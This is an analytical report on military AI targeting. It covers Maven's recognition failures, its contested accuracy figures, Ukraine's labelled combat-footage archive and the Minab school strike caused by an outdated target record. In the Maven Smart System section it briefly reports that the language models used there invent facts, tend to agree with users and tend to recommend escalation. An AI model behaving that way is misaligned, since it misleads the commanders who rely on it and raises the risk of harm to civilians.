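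When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Maven's models couldn't recognise tanks, because Maven's footage came mostly from wars against insurgents, who had few. The models also couldn't recognise objects in snow, which changes the colour of the ground and can hide a vehicle's edges. Detection scores fell to between 10% and 30%.

The models also failed to distinguish intact tanks from tanks with their turrets blown off, so analysts couldn't use the models to assess battle damage. If annotators label both intact and wrecked tanks "tank", the loss is lowest when the model treats them alike, so more pictures labeled this way would not have solved the problem. Someone has to make "destroyed tank" a separate class and find enough examples of it, which is hard before a war starts.

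The Americans gathered more satellite images, including pictures of the long column of Russian tanks on the road to Kyiv, and had the companies that supplied the models retrain them. The column was easy to label because an annotator could be fairly sure what the vehicles were. But a tank in a line on an open road looks quite different from one hidden under trees, so these images probably helped less with camouflaged vehicles.

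*Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026) describes officers calling Microsoft and Amazon to get better models overnight. But the computing was only the last step. According to Kraus, the 18th Airborne Corps was not frequently passing "points of interest" to the Ukrainians until May, after it had resolved some early technical difficulties. By then Russia had withdrawn from around Kyiv. Not all of the delay was due to data, but Manson seems right to conclude that if AI is meant to speed up the opening days of a war, it matters a great deal that the models aren't ready until later.

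After that the system became much more useful. On some days the Corps shared 70 points of interest with Maven's help, and its record was 267. These counts don't measure how many points were correct or how many vehicles Maven missed.

A change in the weather can make a model less accurate even within the same country. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes how soldiers of the 18th Airborne Corps noticed that a model had got worse as the weather shifted, and worked with the developers to improve it. The Corps could do this quickly because it ran development in 90-day cycles that ended in exercises, with the engineers close at hand. The improvement also depended on the soldiers noticing the problem, which would be harder for an operator who sees only the detections and cannot count the misses.

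In 2023 the Pentagon made a large effort to photograph Chinese ships, trying to collect the data before it was needed. The resulting models could sometimes recognise a Chinese destroyer, and officials demonstrated this to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Manson says that accuracy is still lower than anyone would want, despite the enormous amount of data.

One reason is that some of the boats that carry the software have only one camera, and a drop of spray on the lens can make the model lose track of a ship. Adding images with spray to the training set might help if the drop only blurs the picture. If the drop hides the ship completely, more training data will not help, and the boat needs a second camera.

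The Pentagon may accept more errors at sea than on land, because a missile that misses a ship usually hits water. A recogniser is also more precise where few of the ships are civilian. Suppose it detects 80% of enemy ships but mislabels 20% of civilian ships as enemies. In a stretch of sea with 90 enemy ships and 10 civilian ones, it labels 72 ships as enemies correctly and 2 wrongly, so its precision is 97%. With 10 enemy ships and 90 civilian ones, it labels 8 correctly and 18 wrongly, and precision drops to 31%. The tolerance for error therefore depends on whether civilian ships have left the area, which the recogniser can't determine.

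### The figures of 60%, 84% and 30%

According to the most widely quoted figures, Maven's software is about 60% accurate, falling below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility, while human analysts are 84% accurate. Military Times attributes these figures to Pentagon data in a 2024 Bloomberg report, which is probably Manson's own magazine article about Maven Smart System. She told Hendrix that the article came out after she visited the 18th Airborne Corps around 2023 for an unclassified demonstration.

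The percentages describe how often the software or a person correctly identified an object. Military Times doesn't give the number of images or the kinds of object, or say whether the people and the software looked at the same pictures. The 60% could refer to recall or precision. Manson's figures for the Philippines and Ukraine have the same ambiguity, so ranking all these numbers on one scale would be a mistake.

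They do agree that accuracy falls by roughly half or more when conditions change. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), a summary of press reporting, adds from Manson's book that the first generation of models fell below 30% accuracy in new terrain with uncertain conditions, and at times below 10%.

No newer overall accuracy figure seems to be public. CSIS writes that by all accounts the system has improved dramatically since exercises in 2023 and 2024, but the assessment it starts from is about how much work a small targeting team could do, not accuracy. The 60% may well be out of date, but nobody outside the programme can tell by how much.

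### Why the comparison with people is hard

The 84% figure is unusual because, for much of Maven's history, the team had no measure of human accuracy to compare its models with. Manson told The Wire China that this was partly why the team struggled to test them. Without knowing how often analysts were wrong, nobody could tell whether a model that was wrong 40% of the time was an improvement.

A fair baseline would require analysts and software to search the same images under realistic time pressure. It would also require a third party to establish what was there, which is difficult because the answers usually come from other people looking at the same images. If those people make mistakes, some of the model's apparent errors will actually be theirs.

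Maven's developers also argued that the comparison was unfair because software can search areas far too large for people to look at, and people can then check what it finds. As a hypothetical example, suppose 100 enemy vehicles are spread evenly over an area so large that analysts have time to view only a tenth of the images. If the analysts detect 84% of the vehicles in the images they view, they find about 8. Software that detects 60% of the vehicles and searches all the images finds 60.

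The advantage shrinks on unfamiliar ground. At 30% accuracy the software finds 30 vehicles, and at 10% it finds 10, hardly more than the analysts found alone. False detections also take up time. If half of the detections are wrong, the software reports 60 false vehicles along with the 60 real ones. A person who judges 84% of these correctly will still accept about 10 of the false ones.

So the developers were right that the software can be useful even if it is less accurate than a person. But its usefulness depends on someone having the time to check each detection, and much of the Pentagon's later effort has gone into making the process faster.

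### Maven Smart System and its language models

Soldiers see the recognisers' output on a platform called Maven Smart System. In 2024 the version at Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 sources of data, including satellites, drones, radar and intercepted signals. Computer-vision models mark possible targets with yellow boxes. A user can select one, compare the available weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike, and order the attack from the same screen.

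Maven is a decision-support system because a person approves the target, but the remaining human role can be small. Manson told Hendrix that the designers counted six points in the decision cycle where a person was involved. With Maven Smart System, computers replace people at three of these points, and the person becomes a supervisor at another. Rozouvan writes in *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting* that a person can approve a target and leave the software to connect the sensor to the weapon.

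Large language models, which are trained on enormous amounts of text, were added later. Sean Batir, a former Maven technology chief, told Manson that they can identify patterns over time in thousands of detections, and help analysts interpret what an enemy intends and plan a response. They don't find the targets in the images, but Military Times reports that Anthropic's Claude ranks targets by strategic importance and drafts legal justifications for strikes. Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out in 2026 over limits on Claude's use, but Manson said after the dispute began that Claude was still supporting operations in Iran.

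An NGA official told Manson that computer vision makes targeting ten times faster and that language models make it another five times faster. GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026) reports the fivefold gain as a rise from about 1,000 to 5,000 targets a day. These figures are for targets the system can process, and the number struck is much lower. Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* cites a White House count of more than 13,000 targets struck in the first 38 days of the war, or about 340 a day, although the US hit more than 1,000 in the first 24 hours.

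Palantir's claims are even bolder. In Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran*, the company's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, says that planning about a thousand targets for the 2003 Iraq war took 50 to 100 people six months, and that one person has now planned twice as many in two weeks. Taken literally, this means one person now plans at least 1,300 times as many targets per week as each planner did in 2003. Sankar gives no evidence for the claim, and it's hard to believe the two jobs involved the same amount of checking.

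Probasco reports that in exercises, about 20 people using Maven Smart System matched the performance of a targeting cell that had more than 2,000 staff in the 2003 war. Army leaders hope to reach 1,000 decisions an hour. If 20 people divided those decisions equally, each would have 72 seconds per decision, and less if two people had to look at the same target. One officer described to Manson how he approved the software's suggestions: "Accept. Accept. Accept." According to GZERO Media, he could see little of why the software had flagged them.

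Speed is also easier to measure than error. Probasco reports that the general in charge judged the developers by the efficiency of targeting. This was reasonable because it left them free to change the software instead of following a fixed plan. But a team judged on efficiency will probably get faster, whether or not it makes fewer mistakes.

CSIS gives no error rate for the language models. Manson lists known weaknesses, including invented facts and tendencies to agree with the user and recommend escalation, and says the military does not yet have sufficient fixes for them. Language models can also build on the recognisers' errors. Random mistakes may partly cancel out over thousands of detections, but a consistent mistake will look like a pattern. If a recogniser repeatedly labels snow-covered tractors as tanks, a language model might report that an armoured unit is gathering.

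### The case for machine search

The military's argument for Maven is that machines notice things that tired or overloaded people miss. The person in the bushes in Somalia is a good example, since the mistake could have led to American deaths. People who worked on Maven also argue that better detection would save civilians and prevent attacks on friendly troops. Maven was not used in the 2021 US drone strike that killed ten civilians in Kabul. One team member wrote that the civilians would have been alive if Google, which left the programme after its employees protested in 2018, had not delayed it.

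This is possible, but it's a guess, because the test never took place. Kraus can easily see how AI could save lives by spotting civilians quickly, but finds the overall effect on civilian deaths unclear. A more efficient system can also lead commanders to order more strikes.

In October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the village of Barisha in Syria. According to Shabibi, who draws on Manson's book, Maven detected a nearby vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. The attack killed two men and blew off the right arm of a third, Barakat, who said they were farm labourers on their way home from work. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review.

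If Barakat's account is true, the recogniser still correctly detected a vehicle. The error was treating it as hostile, which is a question of intelligence and command. Better detection would not have protected these men, who might have driven home safely if the software had not detected them. Machine search can reduce civilian harm only if somebody uses the extra information to work out who is in the vehicle, and there may be very little time for that during a raid.

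### Civilian deaths in Somalia before and after Maven

In an investigation published in November 2026, Shabibi also tries to measure the effect over many strikes. She uses Airwars' records of alleged US strikes in Somalia to compare the two years before Maven arrived in December 2017 with the two years after. Bot Mutiny reports the counts, and the deaths per strike in the table are calculated from them.

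| | Two years before | Two years after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed (minimum) | 25 | 79 |
| Civilians killed per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

Civilian deaths more than tripled, but most of the increase came with a 2.4-fold rise in the number of strikes. Deaths per strike rose by about a third. The share of strikes that harmed civilians also rose, from roughly 9 of 64 to a little over 30 of 153. With so few strikes, this difference could easily be due to chance.

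The comparison also has no control group, and much besides the software changed. The Intercept (2019) reports that in March 2017 President Trump designated parts of Somalia as "areas of active hostilities". Before that, US forces needed near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The administration also let lower-ranking commanders approve strikes, and the military made more use of private contractors. These changes could have increased both the number of strikes and the harm from each one.

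These causes are even harder to separate because the looser rules came about nine months before Maven. The "before" period therefore mixes 15 months under the old rules with nine under the new ones. Comparing those nine months with the period after December 2017 would be more informative, although it would involve even fewer strikes. It would also help to know when operators were using Maven, because they disconnected it soon after it arrived and it can't have contributed to strikes while it was disconnected.

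Shabibi's more cautious conclusion, that there is no evidence Maven reduced harm, is sound. The figures can't show that Maven increased harm or rule out that it helped a little. If the looser rules had raised deaths per strike by half and Maven had then cut them by a tenth, the result would have been about 0.53 deaths per strike, almost exactly the rate Airwars found.

A better study would compare strikes that used Maven with similar strikes that didn't, but the Pentagon keeps the number of Maven-assisted strikes classified. It has disclosed Maven's use at least once, when Central Command's chief technology officer said the software had helped identify the targets of a set of strikes in Iraq. The Pentagon later admitted that those strikes caused one civilian casualty, whom Airwars identified as Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. The officer's statement covered the strikes as a group,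 so it doesn't establish what Maven contributed to the one that killed him.

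## Ukraine's combat image archive: what five million labelled frames can and cannot teach

Maven's models failed in Ukraine in 2022 because their training footage contained few tanks and little snow. Ukraine has since collected the kind of footage they lacked. Its defence ministry runs a platform called Avengers Labs, which holds 5 million labelled frames from the war, and companies use them to train image-recognition models for drones. The archive covers conditions that no test range can reproduce, but crews recorded it while fighting and were not trying to give a balanced picture of the battlefield.

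### From roadside cameras to Avengers Labs

CSIS's early 2025 study *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* describes how the archive began. In 2022 a group of volunteers, later called the Avengers team, labelled video from fixed cameras along major roads and trained models to track Russian columns. After the Russians withdrew from the north, few vehicles passed the cameras and the models lost much of their value. The team switched to drone footage and had to start again with new angles, resolutions and object sizes.

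Volunteers and private companies did much of the labelling, as they had for Maven, but the team gave them common rules that covered resolution, season and other details. The team also built a separate validation set to test models. For a model trained to detect a particular Russian tank, this set includes images of that tank in other colours, in bushes and under anti-drone nets. This is a harder test than the random split in ATRNet-STAR, provided that the team puts all frames from a flight in either the training set or the validation set, because two frames taken a second apart are almost identical.

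For the same reason, 5 million frames is less than it sounds. The ministry's figure is for frames, though some news outlets report it as videos, and at 30 frames per second 5 million frames is about 46 hours of video. *How Ukraine's Exclusive War Data Trains AI*, published by the state-backed outlet UNITED24 Media, says that the frames come from tens of thousands of flights, which is an average of no more than about 500 frames, or 17 seconds, per flight. Having so many flights helps in training a model, because a new flight adds more variety than another minute of an old one.

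Most of the frames come from DELTA, the system Ukrainian units use to share what they see on the battlefield. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models* lists what the frames show: tanks, artillery, air defence systems, infantry and aerial targets such as Shahed attack drones.

Ukrainian state bodies built a separate platform, Brave1 Dataroom, with Palantir. More than 100 Ukrainian companies had access by June 2026, according to the ministry's *Over 100 Ukrainian companies are already leveraging Brave1 Dataroom*. The platform's data includes ordinary and thermal images of aerial targets in different weather and light, which companies use to develop drones that intercept Shaheds. Finding Shaheds is easier than finding targets on the ground, because the sky is less cluttered and a civilian aircraft is unlikely to look like a Shahed.

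A third archive is American. Zavadska (2026) reports in *Half a Million Hours of Ukraine Drone Footage Added to AI Dataset* that the company Enabled Intelligence has assembled more than 500,000 hours of drone footage from the war.

### Training on images that the developer cannot see

Ukraine announced in March 2026 that it would let allies train drone software on its data, according to Reuters' *Ukraine opens battlefield data access to allies' AI models* (2026). Britain became the first foreign partner. Up to 12 British companies will get access once they pass Ukrainian export controls, according to LB.ua's *Британські оборонні компанії отримають доступ до української ШІ-платформи Avengers Labs* (2026). More than 30 Ukrainian companies already train models on the platform, and three of the resulting products are in use at the front, according to the same report. Denmark joined in November,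 according to the ministry's *Ukraine and Denmark launch strategic cooperation in defence AI* (2026).

To join, a Ukrainian company must first show that it has no ties to Russia and is not under sanctions. It can then ask for footage that suits its drone, such as footage from a certain altitude or type of camera. The company submits its training and validation code, and the platform runs the code in a closed environment, or "sandbox". The company gets a trained model but can't copy the frames. Access is free, but the company must license its software to the Ukrainian military.

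Livingstone (2026) reports in *Ukraine’s deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies* that the ministry removes identifying details and releases the data after a delay to protect soldiers who are still fighting.

These safeguards make a model harder to improve. According to Головне в Україні's *Україна відкрила союзникам унікальну базу з п’яти мільйонів бойових відео*, a Ukrainian summary of a New York Times report from November 2026, companies don't view the combat videos directly. If a model keeps mistaking haystacks for howitzers, developers can tell from the error rate that something is wrong, but somebody has to look at the images to find the cause.

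### What a test range can't supply

Test ranges usually offer a few intact vehicles in decent weather, but a user of Avengers Labs can select tanks in winter or trucks at night. The thermal images are especially useful because a vehicle's appearance in them depends on its temperature. A tank with a warm engine can stand out against snow, while one that has been parked for hours may almost disappear, so a recogniser needs examples of both.

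CSIS reports that operators watching live drone video log destroyed vehicles as well as tank positions and artillery strikes. These records could provide the examples of wrecked tanks that Maven lacked in 2022. UNITED24 Media mentions other footage in which a soldier jumps and a driver swerves to avoid a drone, reactions that would be hard to stage realistically.

But nobody designed this collection to prevent filming conditions from coinciding with particular targets. If most of the artillery appears in video from high altitude and most of the infantry in video from low-flying attack drones, a network could use altitude to tell them apart, much as Shaya's network used the steep viewing angle. Ukrainian teams may have reduced this risk unintentionally. CSIS found that they prefer several small models, each for a particular kind of footage, because these are more accurate and run on cheap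 chips. If all the images for one model come from similar altitudes, altitude is less useful for distinguishing targets.

### What the models do on a drone

Some models run on the ground, where they process live video from reconnaissance drones and mark possible targets for an operator. BBC's *The new AI arms race changing the war in Ukraine* reported more than 50,000 video streams a month in late 2025, and the ministry now puts the figure at more than 100,000.

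Software commonly guides attack drones in the last stretch of the flight. The operator picks a target on the screen, and the software steers the drone towards it even if jamming cuts the radio link. The software has to find the same object in each new frame as it appears larger, turns or passes behind a tree. It doesn't have to decide whether the object is a tank, let alone a lawful target, because the operator has already done so.

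CSIS, which interviewed Ukrainian officers and manufacturers, reports that this kind of guidance raises the share of successful attacks from 10–20% to 70–80%. One or two drones can then achieve what would otherwise take eight or nine. These rates also depend on jamming and pilot skill, so they do not measure how well software recognises targets.

The ministry also describes a use in which a drone flies to an assigned area, finds a target itself and acts on its mission instructions. If those instructions let it attack without further approval, the drone is an autonomous weapon system. Fakti.bg reports that most AI drones in use still need a person to confirm the target, but that Russia and Ukraine have both used a small number of fully autonomous attack drones. One of the Russian drones killed three people in a town in southern Ukraine in July 2026, according to Головне в Україні.

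Before launching such a drone, a soldier chooses a type of target, such as "tanks", from a menu. These types correspond to categories of labelled footage in Avengers Labs, so the annotators' decisions about what to call a tank help determine what the drone will attack.

### Under 5% false signals, but fewer than half the targets

The head of a company that trained a combat model on Avengers Labs said that the rate of false signals in training was below 5%. Ihor Matviyuk, director of the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told Military Times that automatic targeting captures "less than half of the targets" because they are camouflaged. The two men were probably describing different software, but both statements could be true of the same recogniser, since one that gives few false signals can still miss many targets.

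The simplest explanation is that one figure measures precision and the other measures recall. Suppose 100 vehicles are in a wood and the recogniser reports 47, of which 45 are real. Only 4% of its detections are false, but it has missed 55 vehicles. A high decision threshold tends to produce this result, because camouflaged vehicles often get low scores.

This explanation works only if "false signals" means false detections. Головне в Україні treats missed targets as a separate error, but UNIAN's *Україна "дарує" союзникам 5 мільйонів відео з війни для навчання ШІ*, a summary of the same New York Times report, counts them as false signals. If UNIAN is right, the model missed very few of the targets in its training or test images.

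A recogniser that scores well against the labels could still miss half of the targets at the front, because annotators can label only what they notice. Suppose a drone films 100 tanks and the annotators see 50 of them. A recogniser that finds 48 of those 50 and none of the others has a recall of 96% according to the labels, but 48% in reality. If it detected an unlabelled tank, the test would count that as a false detection. Missing labels in the training data would also push the model to ignore similar tanks.

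Better labels can solve part of this problem. Annotators can go back and label a hidden tank in older video when a later flight reveals where it was, but they can't label tanks that nobody ever found.

The ministry's claim that its software detects 70% of all enemy targets in real time calls for the same caution, because nobody has a complete list of enemy targets. The 70% is presumably a share of those that people eventually confirmed. Matviyuk's "less than half" is an experienced user's estimate, not a published count. It is more useful than the ministry's figure for planning a search of a wood, but less useful for deciding whether the software can save analysts time.

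### Crews film what they are looking for

Attack drones usually fly towards something that a person has already found, so their footage contains few targets that people failed to spot. The selection continues after the flight. CSIS reports that the software gives low priority to live video from relatively empty fields, and Yurii Myronenko, the ministry's inspector general, told UNITED24 Media that data directly relevant to operations comes first. This makes sense for an army short of analysts, but footage that nobody looks at is unlikely to be labelled.

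A recogniser also needs pictures of things that are not targets, such as tractors, farmyards and mud. A shortage of these weakens both training and testing. A recogniser that detects 80% of vehicles, but also reports a vehicle in 2% of empty frames, has a precision of about 98% on a test set in which half of the frames contain a vehicle. Precision drops to 17% on a patrol where only 5 frames in 1,000 contain one, which is closer to what a drone would encounter if it searched an area by itself.

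The archive is also limited to one war. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS warns that a model trained on Russian equipment in Ukrainian terrain may not find Iranian missile launchers in a desert. Britain and Denmark worry mainly about Russia, so the archive would give them pictures of the right vehicles, but they would still need images from the places where they expect to fight.

### The enemy changes its appearance

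Both armies use camouflage and decoys, and change them when the other side learns to see through them. CSIS concludes that recognisers need a continuous supply of new battlefield data to stay accurate. An unnamed expert quoted by UNIAN expected a Russian method of fooling Ukrainian drones to work only for a while, because the systems keep learning.

Some changes take longer to learn than others. Zvook, a Ukrainian network of microphones that recognises drones and missiles by their sound, needs about a week to collect enough recordings of a new type. Its engineers then update all the sensors remotely. A new form of concealment probably takes longer to learn, because it can look different on every vehicle and against every background.

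A large archive can hide the problem. If 50,000 of the 5 million frames show a new kind of cover, they make up 1% of the total. A model that is right on 96% of the older frames and only 40% of the new ones still scores 95.4% overall. Engineers should therefore report accuracy on the latest footage separately and give it more weight in training. The delay that protects soldiers is a disadvantage here, because companies get the newest pictures late. (How to test a system against an enemy who keeps adapting is also a problem for the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09.)

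### Civilians, wounded soldiers and people who surrender

The ministry's list of what its frames cover includes infantry but not civilians, the wounded or those who surrender, all of whom the law protects. The UK government's *New partnership set to see the UK and Ukraine develop battle winning* contains an almost identical list. Both lists give only examples, so labels for protected people may exist, but neither government has mentioned any in its announcements.

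According to CSIS, the Ukrainian company ZIR trained its software on open-source data, and the software can identify civilian cars and minivans. CSIS lists these vehicles as "target types" together with tanks and infantry. We can't tell from the name of the class whether it would help a drone avoid civilian cars or attack those that soldiers are using.

The archive almost certainly contains pictures of wounded soldiers. UNIAN describes raw footage in which small drones catch up with Russian soldiers and kill them, and some such attacks must leave survivors. But if annotators label every soldier "infantry", the model will learn to treat a wounded man like an armed one, just as Maven's models treated wrecked tanks like intact ones.

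*Developing a Trusted Human-AI Network for Humanitarian Benefit* (2021) rates the recognition of protected symbols, basic signs of surrender and possibly people out of the fight as "easy to difficult, but not impossible". Its example of an easy case is a red cross on a hospital tent, which has a fixed shape and colour. Surrender is harder to recognise because it takes place over several seconds. In a single frame, a man with his arms raised may be surrendering or climbing out of a trench, and a man lying still may be wounded or hiding. In a distant thermal image, a person may be only a few pixels high.

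*A Cross-Frequency Protective Emblem* (2023) suggests using pose estimation, which infers a person's state from their posture. The paper calls for images split evenly between combatants and non-combatants in different situations, and between day and night. Combat footage is unlikely to be this balanced. If 1,000 out of a million frames of soldiers showed a surrender, a model could label every frame as showing no surrender and still be right 99.9% of the time. Those 1,000 frames might also come from only a few dozen incidents.

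The same paper proposes that software should recognise people who are actively fighting and exclude everyone else. This would protect the wounded without the software having to recognise wounds. Armies may not like the proposal, though, because the law also lets them attack enemy soldiers who are resting or walking to the front.

Medical research could provide some of the missing labels. *ATRACT* (2026) describes an autonomous system to support casualty triage (deciding who needs treatment first). Many false alarms are acceptable in a system that looks for casualties, because each one only requires somebody to take a second look. An attack drone that mistook healthy enemy soldiers for casualties as often would spare many of them, and its users would be tempted to raise the threshold for classifying someone as wounded.

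For now the main safeguard is the operator. Matviyuk says a person always orders the final strike, to avoid hitting civilians. This works until the software takes over. CSIS gives an average lock-on distance of 1 km in combat, which a drone flying at 100 km/h covers in 36 seconds. If jamming has cut the link, the operator cannot see a soldier drop his rifle and raise his hands during that time, and cannot call off the attack.

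### Could an outside reviewer check the archive?

A reviewer could learn a good deal on the platform without taking any images away. With the same access as a developer, they could submit code that counts the labels by class, season and type of camera. They could also repeat Shaya's test by blanking out the vehicles and checking how much accuracy remains. Partners can already evaluate models on the platform, so this would need the ministry's permission more than new technology.

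Checking whether the labels are right requires someone to look at the frames. UNITED24 Media reports that major firms audit the platform every year, but these audits check whether the data is safe from theft, not whether a "truck" was a truck or whether a man labelled "infantry" had been trying to surrender. A small team with security clearance could relabel a random sample inside the closed environment and publish only how often its labels differed from the originals. It could also publish the number of frames that show civilians or wounded soldiers, which would reveal little to Russia.

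The ministry has reason to be careful, since raw footage could reveal how Ukrainian units operate. But according to Головне в Україні, the licence has no specific clause on human rights, and Ukrainian officials expect each partner government to ensure its companies respect the Geneva Conventions. A partner government that can't see the images would also have to take their quality largely on trust.

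Even full access would not make the trained models readable, as Anna Bacciarelli of Human Rights Watch points out. But after a mistaken attack, access to the frames would at least show whether the training data had included anything like the person or vehicle the drone hit.

### Is data the main constraint?

*War Machine Learning* (Vasankari 2026), a doctoral dissertation at the University of Turku in Finland, draws on six publications to argue that the "data ecosystem" is both the main constraint on military AI and the greatest opportunity to improve it. In a study of sonar images, models failed because the sensor data was poor. In work on reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error, a lack of realistic simulators and operational data made it hard to move from simulation to the real world.

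The demand for Avengers Labs supports this argument, because many Western companies that can build a recogniser can't photograph thousands of Russian vehicles in combat. The experience with Maven in 2022 also supports it.

The argument is less convincing if "data" just means more frames. In the sonar study the weak point was the sensor, and a better archive won't help a drone whose camera can't see through a net. Cheap onboard chips also limit the size of the model. Vasankari avoids these objections partly by defining the data ecosystem to include infrastructure, governance, feedback from operators and the expertise of policymakers. That definition is so broad that it's hard to think of a failure that would count against the thesis.

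Ukraine probably has more video of wounded soldiers under drone attack than any research group could collect, so a shortage of footage may not be the main obstacle to training a model to recognise protected people. To use the video as training data, the ministry would have to create a label for wounded soldiers, pay people to apply it and accept that its drones will sometimes spare a soldier whom they could lawfully have attacked.

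## The Minab school strike: a target label that was out of date

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. By most counts they killed more than 100 children. A US targeting record still listed the building as a naval facility of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC). The label was probably right when someone first wrote it, and became wrong when the building turned into a school. This differs from the errors that can occur in Ukraine's archive when an annotator overlooks a tank.

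### From naval base to school

Satellite images show roughly when the site changed. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* describes a 2013 image in which the school and the base form one compound, and a 2016 image in which a fence separates them and the school has its own entrance. By 2018 the site had brightly painted walls, a soccer pitch and play markings on the ground, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). The school also had a website full of photographs of its pupils and an entry in a local business listing, according to Reuters' *Bombed Iranian girls school had vivid website and years long online presence* (2026).

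The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst's missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026) reports that in 2019 an American analyst examining possible targets in Iran noticed changes at the site and recorded them in a digital tool that had no link to the official targeting database. Staff reviewed the same building several more times in the following years, but nobody corrected the database.

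The database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and often relies on people typing in updates. Under Pentagon doctrine revised in April 2026, it is still the authoritative source for target lists and for no-strike lists, which name places that forces must not attack. In 2020 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, called it "unable to meet current needs". The Pentagon plans to replace it with a more automated system called MARS, but the move is years behind schedule and both systems are now in use.

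Old records were a problem before Maven. In the mid-2010s some of the targeting data for Syria was 10 or 20 years old, and staff worked double shifts and weekends to update it by hand. A similar effort for several thousand targets in North Korea began in 2017, and updating the critical ones alone took more than a year.

The Los Angeles Times adds that, according to the New York Times, targeting officials were using seven-year-old imagery of Minab. The age of the imagery probably explains less than it seems to, because a seven-year-old picture would date from about 2019, and commercial images already showed the pitch and the painted walls in 2018. The school should have been visible in the military's picture unless that picture was older or much less clear. A newer picture would have helped only if somebody had looked at it and asked whether "naval facility" was still the right description.

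### The checks before the strike

Central Command wanted to paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond, and the IRGC's navy was a high priority. Staff entered the Minab site into Maven Smart System with its old classification, and it became one of the recommended targets for the first day. Officials involved in the Pentagon's investigation told the Los Angeles Times that Maven had cut much of the list-making from hours to several minutes.

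Several checks might have caught the mistake. One is "target vetting", which a commander can order under US doctrine and in which officials look at new imagery and at any disagreement about what a target is. Vetting is optional, though one former senior intelligence official called it "unthinkable" to skip it for the opening day of a campaign. Central Command reviewed its targets, but The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that nobody has established whether it ordered vetting.

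The Pentagon also had specialists in preventing civilian harm, who map where civilians live and work around a target. Their review was optional but had become routine. None of them looked at the Minab site. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut Central Command's team from ten people to one, and commanders had decided not to involve the group in planning. The officials could not say whether a review would have raised doubts.

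The Daily Beast's *Pentagon Pete Goons' Lethal Blunder Takes Another Dark Turn* recounts a more damaging report from CNN, that the databases contained warnings that intelligence on Iranian targets was badly out of date, and that senior commanders bypassed these warnings and approved the strikes anyway. Two sources attributed this to "expediency". If the report is right, the commanders knew that some of their records were out of date, though perhaps not which ones were wrong.

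The missile probably hit the building it was aimed at. Reuters found that the school and at least six buildings in the IRGC compound next to it were the only places struck within 5 km between 28 February and 2 March. This suggests that planners had chosen the buildings individually.

According to Reuters' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, a UN fact-finding mission concluded that the US had relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site, and had failed to verify it adequately. This account and the account of an outdated label could both be true, since a report of a commander would seem more credible if the building was listed as a naval facility. But if the mission is right, somebody had a recent reason to think about this particular site, which makes the age of the file a weaker excuse.

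### The death toll and the unpublished investigation

Most of the casualty figures come from Iranian officials. Iran's ambassador to the UN in Geneva said that 150 students had died, and the Iranian Red Crescent put the total at 175. Reuters could not confirm the toll. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults had died (Cohen, 2026, *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*). The chair of the UN mission said in March that more than 168 people had died, most of them schoolgirls (UN News, 2026). Reuters' account of the mission's September report gives a toll of more than 150, including around 120 schoolchildren, and attributes these figures to Iranian officials.

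In June the Los Angeles Times put the toll at an estimated 120 children and nearly 200 people in all. In September it put the toll at more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) gives 156 civilians, including 120 children. In Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school*, the Iranian-American journalist Banafsheh Zand objected that nobody outside the regime had confirmed any number. The more recent reports agree on roughly 120 children, but the total remains uncertain.

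The Pentagon has released very little. In March Hegseth announced an investigation led by a general from outside Central Command and promised to share the truth "when we have it". Central Command received the findings in April but had not published them by 26 November. The US has not publicly accepted responsibility for the strike.

Cohen also reports that, as of early July, nobody had asked Defense Intelligence Agency analysts to review the strike. After a notable strike, they usually go through all the satellite imagery and other intelligence to work out what happened. A US official replied that the investigation was meant to replace this review, and that it was taking time because the failures went back years.

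Nearly everything known about the investigation therefore comes from unnamed officials. They may be well informed, but each could have reasons to blame another office or the software.

### How a correct label expires

Article 52(2) of Additional Protocol I sets a two-part test for a military objective. The object must contribute effectively to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and attacking it must offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. "Purpose" here means the object's intended future use. The United States has not ratified the Protocol, but its armed forces use nearly the same definition.

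Unlike a tank, an ordinary building passes the first part mainly through its use. When the navy moves out and a school moves in, the building no longer contributes to military action and destroying it brings no advantage, even if it looks the same.

The school belonged to a network of 59 schools affiliated with the IRGC. Zand told Fox News that it served the children of naval personnel, and she saw the children as human shields. But teaching the children of military personnel is not a military use, and the UN mission found no evidence that the school had one. The nearby base did not make the school a legitimate target, though it was a reason to take more care in choosing weapons and aim points.

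The rate at which such labels go out of date is unknown, but a hypothetical rate shows how the errors add up. Suppose that every record was right at first, that 2% of sites change use each year, and that none change back. The chance that a record is still right after seven years is 0.98^7, or about 87%, so about 130 in every 1,000 seven-year-old records would be wrong. After 20 years, the age of some of the Syrian data, about 33% would be wrong. If analysts rechecked every site once a year, the share that are wrong would never exceed 2%.

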